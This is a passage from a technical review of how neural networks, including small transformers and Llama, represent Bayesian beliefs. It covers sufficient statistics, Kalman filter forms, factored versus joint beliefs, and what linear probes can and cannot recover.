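Let θ be the probability that a coin lands heads, and start from a uniform prior, which treats all values of θ as equally likely. Each head multiplies the height of the curve at θ by θ, and each tail multiplies it by 1 − θ. After h heads and t tails, the belief is therefore proportional to θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ. Curves of this shape are called beta distributions. The two counts are a sufficient statistic, and the mean of the belief is

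(h + 1) ÷ (h + t + 2)

The mean alone isn't sufficient. One head in one toss and seven heads in ten tosses both give a mean of 0.67, but the standard deviation of the belief is 0.24 in the first case and 0.13 in the second, so another toss would move the first belief further.

Suppose a network stores h and t, and a linear probe is trained to predict the mean from them. If every sequence has the same number of tosses n, the mean is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is linear in h, and the probe is exact. If n varies, a linear probe can't match the mean exactly, because it adds the same amount for every head, while a head's actual effect depends on how many tosses came before it. The first head raises the mean from 0.50 to 0.67, but a head that follows 49 heads and 49 tails raises it from 0.50 to only 0.505.

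The loss has a simple formula. The mean differs from ½ by (h − t)/(2(n + 2)). If the coins' biases follow the uniform prior, every h from 0 to n is equally likely, so h − t has a variance of n(n + 2)/3. Writing E for an average over sequences, the best R² is

R² = E[n]² ÷ (E[n(n + 2)] × E[n/(n + 2)])

| Number of tosses, evenly spread | Best R² |
|---|---|
| The same in every sequence | 1 |
| 50 to 100 | 0.96 |
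| 1 to 10 | 0.90 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.79 |
| 1 to N, as N grows | 0.75 |

Changing the probe's target removes the loss. Suppose the coin has one of 99 possible biases, from 0.01 to 0.99, and the probe uses a softmax to give each one a probability. After h heads and t tails, the logarithm of the belief at θ is h ln θ + t ln(1 − θ) plus a constant that is the same for every θ. Apart from that constant, this is linear in h and t, so the probe recovers the whole belief exactly, however many tosses there were.

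### Precision and the mean

A Gaussian belief about a quantity has a mean m and a variance v. Another way to describe it is by its precision, λ = 1/v, and the precision times the mean, η = λm. If a measurement x has Gaussian noise with variance r, the update in these coordinates is just addition:

λ after x = λ + 1/r

η after x = η + x/r

A network that adds up evidence might therefore store λ and η. To recover the mean, a probe would have to divide one by the other. Linear and polynomial probes can only approximate this division.

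If all sequences have the same precision λ, the mean is a fixed multiple of η and a linear probe can recover it exactly. If the precision varies, the best R² is E[λ]² ÷ E[λ²], assuming that the mean averages zero and doesn't depend on the precision, which is roughly true once the data outweigh the prior. This gives 0.82 if the precision varies evenly between 1 and 10, and 0.60 if half the sequences have a precision of 1 and half have 10. R² is the same if the network stores the mean and the probe predicts η.

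As with the coin, a softmax probe over many possible values avoids the problem. The log of a Gaussian belief at a value z is ηz − λz²/2 plus a constant, which is linear in η and the precision λ but not in the mean and variance. The probe therefore favours networks that store precision, just as a softmax probe for the tiger favours networks that store log-odds.

### The two forms of the Kalman filter

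The Kalman filter is the standard method for tracking a moving quantity, such as an aircraft's position, from noisy measurements. If the motion and the measurements are linear with Gaussian noise, the belief stays Gaussian. Engineers use both a covariance form of the filter, which stores the mean and variance, and an information form, which stores λ and η. *Bellman filtering and smoothing for state-space models* (2020) derives one form's variance update from the other's with a standard matrix identity, so the two forms represent the same belief.

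For a single quantity that drifts randomly between measurements, adding variance q each time, the steps are:

| Step | Mean and variance | Precision and η |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement x arrives | m′ = (rm + vx)/(v + r), v′ = vr/(v + r) | η′ = η + x/r, λ′ = λ + 1/r |
| The quantity drifts | m′ = m, v′ = v + q | η′ = η/(1 + qλ), λ′ = λ/(1 + qλ) |

Each form makes one step easy and the other awkward, as with the moving tiger, where each growl added a term to the log-odds but the switch between doors applied an affine map to the probability.

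With many unknowns, the choice of form also affects how hard it is to read out a single one. In *A Provably Consistent Method for Imposing Sparsity in Feature-based SLAM Information Filters*, Walter, Eustice and Leonard compare the two forms for a robot that maps landmarks while working out its own position. In the covariance form, the belief about one landmark is that landmark's entries in the mean and covariance. In the information form, a new measurement changes only a few entries, but recovering the mean requires inverting the whole precision matrix. A linear probe for one landmark's position could therefore fail on a network that uses the information form, even if it has a complete map.

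An experiment with a simple tracking task may not distinguish the two forms. *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2018) points out that the filter's covariance update doesn't involve the observed data. If q and r are both 1 and the filter starts with no prior knowledge, the variance after each of the first four measurements is 1, 0.667, 0.625 and 0.619, whatever the measurements were. After that the variance barely changes, so η is almost a fixed multiple of the mean, and linear probes for either will do equally well. To separate them, an investigator has to vary the noise or the number of measurements between sequences.

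The same two kinds of coordinates appear when beliefs aren't Gaussian. *The Score Kalman Filter* (Iwasaki, Bloch and colleagues, 2026) writes the logarithm of a belief as a polynomial, which can describe a belief with several peaks if its degree is at least 4. For measurements that suit this form, new evidence adds to the polynomial's coefficients. The filter predicts motion using the belief's moments (the averages of x, x² and so on), so it converts between moments and coefficients at every step. A Gaussian's mean can be computed from its coefficients with a division, but there is generally no such simple formula for these richer beliefs. A probe for the mean could therefore do badly on a network that stored the coefficients.

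### When does a fixed-size summary exist?

Two counts are enough for a coin no matter how often it lands. Koopman (1936), in *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic*, gave one version of a theorem, also named after Pitman and Darmois, about when this is possible. Suppose the observations are independent draws from one distribution with an unknown parameter θ. Under certain conditions, a sufficient statistic can stay the same size as observations accumulate only if the distribution has the form

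p(x | θ) = c(x) exp(f(θ)·g(x)) ÷ Z(θ)

Distributions of this form make up an exponential family. The summary consists of the number of observations and the sum of g(x) over them. For a coin, g(x) is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance are both unknown, g(x) is the pair (x, x²), so the summary consists of the number of observations, their sum, and the sum of their squares.

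One condition is smoothness. *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971) records that Pitman and Koopman assumed a differentiable density. Without a condition like this, a single real number could store all the data in its digits. Another condition is that the range of possible observations doesn't depend on θ. If observations are spread evenly between 0 and an unknown limit, the largest one so far is a sufficient statistic, even though these distributions aren't an exponential family.

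The theorem implies that a network with a fixed-size memory must approximate for most other data distributions. An example is the Cauchy distribution with an unknown centre, which produces extreme values so often that no small set of totals is sufficient. Transformers are less affected than recurrent networks because they can access every earlier observation.

Even where the theorem guarantees a summary, it doesn't determine which coordinates a network uses to store it. A network could store the sum, the average or the parameters of the belief. For a Gaussian, the variance of the data is the average of x² minus the square of the average of x, so it isn't a linear function of the sums of x and x². A linear probe for the variance can therefore miss it in a network that stores those two sums, even if every sequence has the same length.

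### Which statistics do small transformers keep?

In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) argued that a perfect next-item predictor must hold a predictive sufficient statistic, a summary that predicts the next item as well as the full history does. They trained three-layer transformers on several artificial sources and probed the activations at the last position, mostly with linear probes.

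Three of the sources were exponential families: a Gaussian with unknown mean and precision, a coin with unknown bias, and an exponential distribution with unknown mean. Each sequence had 500 observations and its own parameters. Probes recovered the mean and precision of the Gaussian and the means of the other two. Zhang and colleagues show these results as plots of recovered against true values, without scores. Probing also worked on sequences whose parameters came from a different range, such as Gaussians with means centred on 5 instead of 1.

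They then probed for the moments of the belief about the parameters. A linear probe was less accurate on the higher moments, and a probe with a hidden layer did better. One would expect this if the network stored simple averages and the moments were nonlinear functions of them, though the hidden layer may have helped only by making the probe more flexible.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the network had memorised its input. A probe on the activations at the tenth observation recovered that observation perfectly but the first nine only roughly. Other probes on the same activations recovered the mean and standard deviation of all ten well, so the network had evidently kept a summary of the observations rather than each individual value.

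The 2024 paper treats the variance as better evidence of a sufficient statistic than the mean, because the training task rewarded predicting the mean. The argument is reasonable, but a linear probe can sometimes recover a quantity like the variance even from a network with random weights, and the experiments didn't include such a network as a control. Every sequence was also the same length, so the results can't show whether the network stored sums or averages.

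A fourth source had four hidden states and 64 symbols. Here the target was the probability of each hidden state at the next step:

| Target | Probe accuracy before the next symbol | Probe accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the next state, before seeing its symbol | 90.8% | 66.6% |
| Belief about the same state, after seeing its symbol | 53.2% | 86.5% |
| That state in the single most likely sequence of states | 59.8% | 80.8% |

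Zhang and colleagues take the 90.8% figure as support for their theory because it is higher than the figures for related targets. Part of the difference comes from timing rather than the kind of target, since the network can't compute a belief that depends on the next symbol before that symbol arrives. After it arrives, the gap between the updated belief and the most likely sequence is under 6 points, compared with the 31 points between 90.8% and 59.8%.

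In the last source, observations were random points inside a hidden rectangle, which was one of 784 possible rectangles on a grid. A probe with a softmax over all 784 identified the rectangle 87.3% of the time after 20 points and 99.5% after 50. An ideal observer would be right about 98% of the time after 20 points, so the network or the probe lost some information. On a grid with uneven spacing, the probe's accuracy fell to 66% after 20 points and 88.5% after 50.

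A probe could reach these scores even if the network didn't store 784 probabilities. For a given number of points, the belief depends only on how far they extend to the left, right, top and bottom. These four numbers are enough that a linear probe with a softmax could pick out the smallest rectangle containing the points. The distributions of the points don't form an exponential family, because the range of possible points depends on the rectangle, but a small summary still exists.

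In the journal version of *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to large language models. They found that, in both synthetic and natural text, the models encode a document's mix of topics as inferred by a standard statistical topic model. In natural text, this target is itself an estimate, so an imperfect fit could be due to either the language model or the topic model.

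### A Gaussian inside Llama

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, Meta's open language model, without training it for the task. They gave it a list of whole numbers drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities give its full predicted distribution for the next number. After about 100 numbers, this distribution closely matched the true one.

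They then collected activations for different values of μ and σ and projected them onto the directions in which they varied most. Changing μ with σ fixed at 100 traced a smooth curve, and changing σ with μ fixed at 500 traced another. Models from two other families showed similar curves.

Sarfati and colleagues call these activations beliefs about μ and σ. In a stricter sense, a belief about μ includes the uncertainty in the estimate. After 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, an ideal observer is still uncertain about μ by about 10. This uncertainty raises the standard deviation of the prediction only from 100 to 100.5. The experiment therefore shows how Llama represents its best estimates of μ and σ, but gives little evidence about whether it represents its uncertainty about them.

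Llama also doesn't update like the simplest ideal observers. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, Llama's predicted mean moved quickly to the new value. Its predicted variance rose sharply and took about 300 tokens to settle. An observer who assumed that the distribution never changed would average all the numbers and predict a mean of only 392 after 300 new ones. A standard Kalman filter would adapt faster, but its variance wouldn't react to the jump. A probe for either observer's belief could fail here in any coordinates, because it targets a belief that Llama doesn't hold.

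### Many local probes or one direction?

Sarfati and colleagues read μ from the curve with linear field probes, which Yocum and colleagues introduced in 2025. A linear field probe has a separate set of weights Ψ(μ) for each possible value of μ. For activations x, it computes the score x·Ψ(μ) for every value, and the estimate is the value with the highest score. The weights should change smoothly with μ, so that the sets form one family.

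Researchers trained a softmax classifier to choose among nine means from 300 to 700, spaced 50 apart. Its accuracy rose from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last. Probes for neighbouring means had similar weights, and the probe for 350 could be approximated from those for 300 and 400.

High accuracy on this task doesn't require much inference. The average of 100 numbers is usually within 10 of the true mean, so rounding it to the nearest of the nine values would be right about 99% of the time. Nor does it show how the network arranges the values. If it stores μ as an angle φ around a circle, the score cos φ cos φᵢ + sin φ sin φᵢ is linear in the stored coordinates and highest for the nearest φᵢ. If it stores μ along a line, the score μᵢμ − μᵢ²/2 does the same job. Without noise, the classifier is perfect either way, but a single linear regression for μ gives different results:

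| How the network stores μ | Nine-way classifier | R² of one linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| Along a straight line | Perfect | 1 |
| Around half a circle | Perfect | 0.99 |
| Around a full circle | Perfect | 0.61 |

Many local probes can therefore succeed where no single direction gives the value. But a single direction can still work when the path is visibly curved, since a linear regression on even half a circle gives an R² of 0.99. Such a regression would be the most direct test, though Sarfati and colleagues don't report one.

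They report that probes transfer only locally. A probe trained to tell 300 from 350 got worse on pairs further along the curve, which they take as a sign of curvature. But such a probe puts its boundary near 325, so it would put 350 and 400 on the same side and score 50% even if μ lay on a straight line. They don't mention moving the boundary for each pair, so this result may be weak evidence of curvature.

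Steering gives better evidence. Sarfati and colleagues moved final-layer activations for a mean of 300 in a straight line towards those for 700. When the predicted mean reached 500, the predicted variance was much too large. Following the curve through the activations for intermediate means kept the predicted distribution close to the right shape. This second result deserves less weight, because the curve passes through activations from real prompts with a mean of 500.

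The widening is still surprising, because a Gaussian prediction should allow straight-line steering at the final layer. The log-probability of a number k is kμ/σ² − k²/(2σ²), plus terms that don't depend on k and cancel in the softmax. With σ fixed, this is linear in μ, so averaging the scores for Gaussians centred on 300 and 700 gives exactly the Gaussian centred on 500. The midpoint may be too wide because Llama gives distant numbers too much probability. A true Gaussian centred on 300 makes 700 about 3,000 times less likely than 300, and a smaller ratio in Llama would widen the midpoint. Llama also normalises its activations before computing scores, which could bend the path.

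The same formula helps explain why they couldn't predict the activations for new combinations of μ and σ by adding the effects of changing each one separately. The scores depend on μ through μ/σ², the precision times the mean. Raising μ from 300 to 700 increases μ/σ² by 0.04 when σ is 100 and by 0.16 when σ is 50, so the two effects shouldn't simply add. Regressions onto μ/σ² and 1/σ² would show whether the surface is flatter in those coordinates.

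## What if the network tracks the parts separately?

An agent is usually unsure about several things at once. Suppose it faces two pairs of doors, with a tiger behind one door in each pair. Its full belief is a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination: both tigers on the left, only the first, only the second, or neither. Its belief about one tiger alone is a marginal distribution, which is found by adding joint probabilities. For example, the probability that the first tiger is on the left is the probability that both are on the left plus the probability that only the first is.

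A network could store the joint distribution or only the marginals. The marginals alone form a factored representation, which is far smaller when there are many parts. If N parts have d states each, the joint distribution has dᴺ − 1 free numbers and the marginals have N(d − 1). With three states per part, that is 242 against 10 for five parts, and about 3.5 billion against 40 for twenty.

### When separate beliefs lose nothing

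The parts are independent under a belief if every joint probability is the product of the matching marginals. The marginals then determine the joint distribution, so a factored representation loses no information.

For this to last, each update has to keep the tigers' positions independent. If the agent hears a separate growl from each pair of doors, the probability of the two growls is a product with one factor for each tiger. Bayes' rule multiplies the old belief by this product, so a belief that was a product stays one. The tigers' positions are then conditionally independent given the observations, so once the agent has heard the growls, learning where one tiger is would not change its belief about the other.

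Other observations break independence. Suppose a keeper who is always right says that both tigers are on the same side. Starting from even odds, the four joint probabilities change from ¼ each to ½, 0, 0 and ½, but both marginals stay at 0.5. An agent that stored only the marginals would lose the keeper's message, so a later growl from the first tiger wouldn't change its belief about the second.

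### What a factored code costs a linear probe

Suppose the parts are independent and a network stores each marginal perfectly. A linear probe is trained to predict one cell of the joint distribution, say the probability that all N tigers are on the left. That probability is the product p₁p₂…p_N, where pᵢ is the belief that tiger i is on the left.

Let the beliefs vary independently across inputs, each with mean m and variance v. For a given pᵢ, the product averages mᴺ⁻¹pᵢ, so the best linear probe gives every belief the weight mᴺ⁻¹. Its predictions have a variance of N·m²ᴺ⁻²·v, and the product itself has a variance of (m² + v)ᴺ − m²ᴺ. Writing c for v/m², the best R² is

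R² = Nc ÷ ((1 + c)ᴺ − 1)

If the beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, c is 1/3 and this becomes (N/3) ÷ ((4/3)ᴺ − 1).

| Number of parts | Beliefs spread from 0.4 to 0.6 | Beliefs spread from 0 to 1 | Beliefs all close to 0 or 1, equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The probe does worst when the network's beliefs are most certain, because their product is then close to a logical AND of many conditions. A polynomial probe can multiply the beliefs, but it needs degree N.

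The loss also depends on how the network stores each part. If it stores log-odds, the logarithm of a joint probability is a sum of one term per part, plus a constant shared by all combinations. A linear probe with a softmax over the combinations then recovers the joint distribution exactly.

A marginal is a sum of joint probabilities, so a linear probe can recover the marginals without loss whether the network uses a joint code or a factored one. We therefore can't tell from the probe's success which code the network uses.

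### Five hidden processes behind one stream of tokens

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, distinguished the two codes by counting dimensions. They ran five hidden processes side by side, three copies of Mess3 and two Bloch Walks. Mess3 is the three-state source behind the fractal in the 2024 belief simplex result, and the compact belief for a Bloch Walk is a point in a disc. At each step, every Mess3 process emitted one of three symbols and every Bloch Walk one of four. A single token encoded all five symbols, so there were 3³ × 4² = 432 possible tokens. The transformer received only the token's number, which didn't show that the token combined five symbols.

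The belief about each of the five processes has two free dimensions, so a factored code needs 10 dimensions. A joint code needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242, of which about 135 would carry 95% of the variance. Before training, about 100 dimensions were needed to capture 95% of the variance in the network's activations. During training, that number fell below 10 and then settled at 11. A linear probe also accurately recovered the belief about each process.

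The main network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few to hold the joint code. A control with 480 dimensions is therefore more important, because the joint code would have fitted easily and the network still used a factored one. Lengthening the sequences from 8 tokens to 33 and 101 made no meaningful difference.

Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, meaning that training favours factored codes even where others would work. The output layer may explain part of this. When the processes are independent, the log-probability of a token is a sum of five terms, one for each symbol. A symbol with three possible values contributes two free differences, and a symbol with four contributes three. Three of the symbols have three values and two have four, so the log-probabilities of all 432 tokens vary in at most 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions.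 A softmax layer can produce those log-probabilities only if they are linear in its input, and Shai and colleagues counted dimensions in the activations just before the final normalisation. The network could have carried extra dimensions there, but its predictions did not require them.

The design also can't distinguish beliefs from predictions, because the belief about each process corresponds one-to-one to the probabilities of that process's next symbol. Processes in which different beliefs give the same next-symbol probabilities would be a better test.

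The embedding matrix, which turns each token into a vector, gives evidence that doesn't depend on the softmax. After training, it had about 12 non-negligible singular values, and its main directions sorted the tokens by their hidden symbols. The network had therefore learned to represent its 432 tokens as combinations of five symbols, and it separated those symbols before any attention took place.

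### Does each part have its own directions?

A factored code could still use the same directions of activation space for different parts. To test this, Shai and colleagues used a "vary-one" analysis. They fixed the symbols of four processes, varied those of the fifth, and subtracted the average activation. They repeated this for many settings of the four fixed processes, pooled the results, and found the directions in which the activations varied most.

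This is a good test for a joint code because the directions along which one belief moves would then depend on the beliefs about the other four. Pooling over many settings would therefore fill up to 2 × 3⁴ = 162 dimensions for each process. In the trained network, two dimensions contained most of the variation for each process and were enough to recover most of the belief's geometry. The Bloch Walks needed up to four dimensions to reach 95% of the variance.

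The dimensions for the five processes added up to 14, against 12 for all the data together. This shows that the subspaces share few directions, but not that they are nearly orthogonal, which is how Shai and colleagues read it. Two lines that meet at an angle of 10° also span two dimensions. The angles between the subspaces are better evidence, because the overlap between the main two-dimensional subspaces of different processes dropped sharply over training for all ten pairs.

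*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* reports more mixing in a similar experiment, which also used three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks, but with different settings for each and a smaller transformer. An unsupervised search recovered all five parts, with R² values from 0.31 to 0.89, averaging 0.61. The plane or three-dimensional projection that best displayed one part always displayed at least one other, which the paper cites as evidence that the parts share directions. However, these projections came from the principal components, which are ordered by variance. If two parts vary by similar amounts, a principal component can blend them even when the parts' own subspaces are orthogonal. Measuring the angles between the subspaces, as Shai and colleagues did, would show whether the two results conflict.

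### When one part influences another

Factoring can work even when the parts depend on each other. In a second experiment, Shai and colleagues linked the five processes in a chain, so that the symbol from one process selected which of three or four versions of the next process ran. This made the processes' states correlated across sequences. But the token reveals every symbol, so an ideal observer always knows which versions ran and can update each belief separately. The transformer again needed about 10 dimensions for 95% of the variance, and linear probes recovered all five beliefs.

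The vary-one analysis doesn't work here, because changing one process also changes those further down the chain. Shai and colleagues suggest using the linear probes' weights to find each part's subspace instead. They point out that accurate probes don't by themselves show that these subspaces are orthogonal.

To break conditional independence, a third experiment swapped the true token for a random one with probability ε. The observer can't tell when this has happened, so its beliefs about the parts become linked.

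Suppose one message reports a growl from each of the two tigers' pairs of doors, with the usual 85% reliability, but 20% of the time a random message replaces the real one. After the message "left, left", the agent should give each tiger a 0.78 probability of being on the left. If it then learns that the first tiger is on the right, it has reason to suspect that the message was noise, and its probability for the second should fall to 0.69. An agent that tracked the tigers separately would leave it at 0.78.

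Shai and colleagues trained networks at noise levels from ε = 0 to ε = 0.5. At every level, the activations first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. Up to ε = 0.05, they stayed close to the factored code. With more noise, they slowly spread into more dimensions as the loss kept falling. Even at ε = 0.5, the final spread of variance looked more like the factored code than the joint one.

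These results fit a bias towards factoring, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that training makes the largest improvements first. In the example, the true probability that both tigers are on the left is 0.63, and multiplying the marginals gives 0.61. Most of the predictive value is in the marginals, so we would expect a network to learn them before the correlation.

The results for recurrent networks were less clear. A simple recurrent network with 32 units needed about 10 dimensions for 95% of the variance, but one with 64 units needed 16. An LSTM, a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory, already spread its variance over more dimensions at 32 units. None of these networks was large enough to hold the joint code. A recurrent network with 256 units was large enough, but its variance was still much closer to the factored pattern. Linear probes found all five beliefs in every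 network.

### Robot maps and traffic monitors

Engineers have used factored beliefs for decades because exact joint beliefs are too large to compute. A floor mapped as a grid of 100 × 100 cells, each empty or occupied, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible maps. An occupancy grid instead stores 10,000 probabilities, one for each cell. Carnegie Mellon University's *Occupancy Grids in 1984* describes how the method began with a cheap sonar sensor whose 30° beam was too wide to pinpoint an object. Its inventors accumulated evidence for each cell separately. Elfes later reviewed this approach in *Using Occupancy Grids for Mobile Robot Perception and Navigation*. The original version treated the cells as independent. *Bayesian Learning of Occupancy Grids* (2019) derives a more general update that includes that version as a special case.

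An observation from a wide beam can link cells. Suppose the beam covers two cells, each with a 0.5 chance of being occupied, and an echo proves that at least one of them is. The three remaining combinations each have a probability of ⅓, so both marginals are ⅔. Multiplying the marginals gives a ⅑ chance that both cells are empty, which the echo has ruled out. If the robot later finds the first cell empty, the second must be occupied, but the grid still gives it a ⅔ chance.

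Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, asked how much harm such errors do as they accumulate. They noted that even when each variable affects only a few others, nearly all the variables become correlated within a few steps. Their filter starts each step with independent beliefs about groups of variables, applies the exact update, and then keeps only each group's distribution. Correlations between groups therefore affect the current update before the filter discards them.

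The errors don't grow without limit, because randomness in the world makes old errors matter less. Boyen and Koller measured error by relative entropy, which is zero when the approximate belief equals the exact one. If each step adds an error of at most ε and removes at least a share γ of the existing error, the expected total stays below

ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … = ε/γ

They tested the filter on a model of freeway traffic with ten variables that form two weakly linked groups of five:

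| Grouping | Average error | Speed-up over exact filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 5, following the model's structure | 0.0006 | 15-fold |
| 3 + 2 + 4 + 1, splitting those groups further | 0.015 | 20-fold |
| 3 + 3 + 4, ignoring the structure | 0.13 | 20-fold |

The theoretical guarantee was much weaker than these results. For the 5 + 5 grouping, γ could be as low as 4 × 10⁻⁸, which would allow a total error 25 million times that of a single step. But the theory roughly predicted the ranking, and the choice of groups changed the error more than 200-fold. In a model of a water treatment plant, overlapping groups had an average error of 0.0015, compared with 0.006 for separate ones.

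McAllester and Singh (1999) built a planning algorithm on the same simplification in *Approximate Planning for Factored POMDPs using Belief State Simplification*, so approximate beliefs of this kind can also guide actions. A trained network might well learn a similar approximation, keeping the strong correlations and dropping the weak ones. In that case, neither the full joint distribution nor a list of single marginals would be quite the right target for a probe.

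### Two reasons for a joint probe to fail

A linear probe for the joint belief can fail because it can't multiply or because the network has lost the correlations. Only in the first case does the network hold the belief:

| What the network stores | Linear probe for joint probabilities | Multiplying the marginals |
|---|---|---|
| Marginals only; parts independent | Falls short | Exact |
| Marginals only; parts correlated | Falls short | Wrong, and no other probe can recover the joint belief |
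| Joint probabilities | Exact | Exact only if the parts are independent |

When the parts are correlated and the network has kept only their marginals, a probe for the joint belief should fail, because the network doesn't represent it. Switching to a more powerful probe would be a mistake, because any success would have to come from the probe itself or from other information in the activations.

An investigator who knows the process can tell the cases apart by computing the exact belief and subtracting the product of its marginals. If the difference is always zero, the joint probe's failure is not evidence that the network is missing information. If it is sometimes nonzero, the difference is a suitable target for a probe. In a transformer, a negative result at one position is still not conclusive, because later positions can attend to the earlier tokens and compute the correlation from them.

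Behaviour can also help show whether a network tracks the parts separately. *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space* (Schwarcz, 2026) introduces a task in which several hidden variables jointly determine each observation and the agent must identify one of them. The paper compares an exact observer with a naive one that updates each marginal separately, using the probability of the observation averaged over all values of the other variables. The naive observer was less accurate and sometimes grew confident in a wrong answer. Boyen and Koller's filter would lose less accuracy because it averages over the current beliefs about the other variables.

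Fully trained LSTMs matched the exact observer's accuracy. Echo state networks, which keep random recurrent connections and train only the readout, levelled off at the naive observer's accuracy. The gap disappeared with a single hidden variable, where factoring loses no information.

The LSTMs output only updates to the separate marginals, so they must have kept the information about interactions in their hidden state. Someone who looked only at the output would have thought the belief was factored. But Schwarcz trained these networks to match the exact observer's belief, so the experiment shows that a recurrent network can keep correlations, but not whether it would if trained only to predict.

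### From five small processes to a language model

Shai and colleagues consider it plausible that larger models factor too, because a joint code for everything in their training data could never fit. For example, a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions is too narrow for the joint distribution over just eight three-state variables, which needs 6,560. But this shows only that a large model must compress its beliefs, which it could also do by dropping variables, keeping only a few correlations, or grouping things in ways that no investigator would think to label.

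The synthetic processes were also unusually easy to separate. Every token carried evidence about all five parts, the number of parts never changed, and in the first two experiments the observations never made beliefs about one part depend on beliefs about another. In ordinary text, a single word can be evidence about the topic, the writer and the tone together, and an observer who is unsure of one will often have to revise the others.

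Jerpelea's experiment, which planted one hidden setting in otherwise ordinary text, comes closer to that situation. Each token gave only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the setting (one growl in the tiger problem gives about 0.27), and the network also had to track everything else in the text. The network's advantage over the control appeared only once the setting had changed within a document, as expected if it had learned how the setting changes. But the probe's target was a marginal, which can be read equally well from a joint code, so the result doesn't show that the network tracks the parts separately.

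For a general language model, the evidence is weaker still. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* found 13 candidate groups of features in Gemma-2-9B. Its main test was whether a group's mixture coordinates predicted the next token better than the group's best single feature. Five candidates passed on at least one set of examples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. This is a weak test, because even a three-way mixture has two free coordinates, and two predictors can beat one without representing a belief. The study could steer the model's text in the intended direction with only one of the five, which scored 0.42, while a random group scored 0.36. Nobody knows the true hidden variables behind this text, so the study had no exact belief, joint or marginal, to compare with the model's activations.

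## Is it still a belief if the network keeps only what its decisions need?

An agent that tracks two tigers separately can lose a correlation it will need later, but agents can also lose information they will never need. If two beliefs call for the same actions from now on, an agent that merges them earns just as much reward, although no probe can tell the two beliefs apart afterwards.

A value-relevant partition separates two beliefs only when the difference between them affects the best action or its value. A variant of the tiger problem shows how coarse such a partition can be.

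### Six growls and one decision

Suppose the agent hears exactly six growls, then either opens a door or declines for a reward of zero. The reliability of the growls and the payoffs for opening a door are the same as before. The lead (left growls minus right growls) can take seven values, so there are seven possible beliefs.

| Lead | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right door | Best action |
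|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 | Decline |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 | Open the right door |
| 4 | 0.9990 | +9.9 | Open the right door |
| 6 | 0.99997 | +10.0 | Open the right door |

Negative leads mirror these, with the left door as the best choice. The seven beliefs therefore fall into three classes, one for each best action. An agent that remembers only the class earns about 8.9 per game on average, exactly as much as one that remembers the lead.

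The agent can't merge beliefs until after the fifth of the six growls. After four growls there are five possible leads, and each requires a different response to the last two growls. After five growls there are six possible leads, which fall into four classes. At a lead of 3 or 5, the agent will open the right door whatever it hears next, so those two leads form one class. At a lead of 1, it will open the right door if the last growl comes from the left and decline if it comes from the right. The negative leads form the other two classes. A probe could therefore recover the full belief from an optimal agent after the fourth growl but fail to recover it after the sixth.

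A probe's score on the merged memory depends on its target. If the target is the probability, the probe can do no better than give leads of 2, 4 and 6 their average belief, 0.994, but its R² is still 0.999 because the three beliefs are so close together. If the target is the log-odds, the best R² is 0.90. If the target is the exact lead, the probe is right only 44% of the time. An investigator who saw only the first score could not tell that the agent had discarded anything.

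### What the theories preserve

Poupart and Boutilier (2000), in *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs*, argued that an approximate belief should be judged by the reward lost from using it, not by its distance from the true belief. In the six-growl game, opening the right door is worthwhile if the belief is above 0.909. Understating a belief of 0.97 by 0.02 therefore loses no reward, but the same error at 0.92 would change the action.

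Poupart and Boutilier (2002), in *Value-directed Compression of POMDPs*, then asked how far an agent can compress its belief without any such loss. They set two conditions. The compressed belief must determine the current expected reward, and together with the next action and observation it must determine the next compressed belief. If both hold, the agent can work out the value of any policy without going back to the full belief.

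Poupart and Boutilier give a procedure for finding the smallest linear compression. It starts with the list of rewards in each hidden state and multiplies it by the matrix for each pair of action and observation. It keeps each result that isn't a weighted sum of those it already has, and repeats until nothing new appears. In a small test problem about fetching coffee, they compressed a belief over 32 states to seven numbers without losing anything needed for planning. An agent that stored only those numbers could plan perfectly, but it wouldn't have the full belief, because many different beliefs share the same seven numbers. Poupart and Boutilier also note that a problem with randomly chosen dynamics and rewards would almost never allow such compression, so any savings come from structure in the problem.

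The 2002 conditions are stricter than they may look because they cover every policy, including bad ones. In the six-growl game, one policy is to open the right door regardless of the growls. Its expected reward is a linear function of the belief that the tiger is on the left, so anyone who can compute that reward can recover the belief. A compression that is lossless in this sense must therefore keep all seven beliefs distinct.

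In *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) use similar conditions without starting from a belief. They call a summary of the history an information state if it gives the same expected reward for every action, and the same probabilities for its own next value, as the full history does. It doesn't have to predict the next observation. For example, if an agent works in a room with a television that shows random static, and the picture never affects the reward or the rest of the world, an information state can leave the picture out.

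A sufficient statistic for control therefore need not determine the belief. In another of their examples, the reward depends only on how far a quantity is from zero, and positive and negative values behave symmetrically. The size of the quantity is then an information state, although it doesn't reveal the sign. Subramanian and colleagues note that an earlier definition also required the summary to predict the hidden state, which their own definition doesn't require.

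They also prove a bound for summaries that meet the conditions only approximately. Suppose the predicted reward is always within ε of the true one, and the predicted distribution of the next summary is within δ of the true one. Over T steps, the resulting policy loses at most

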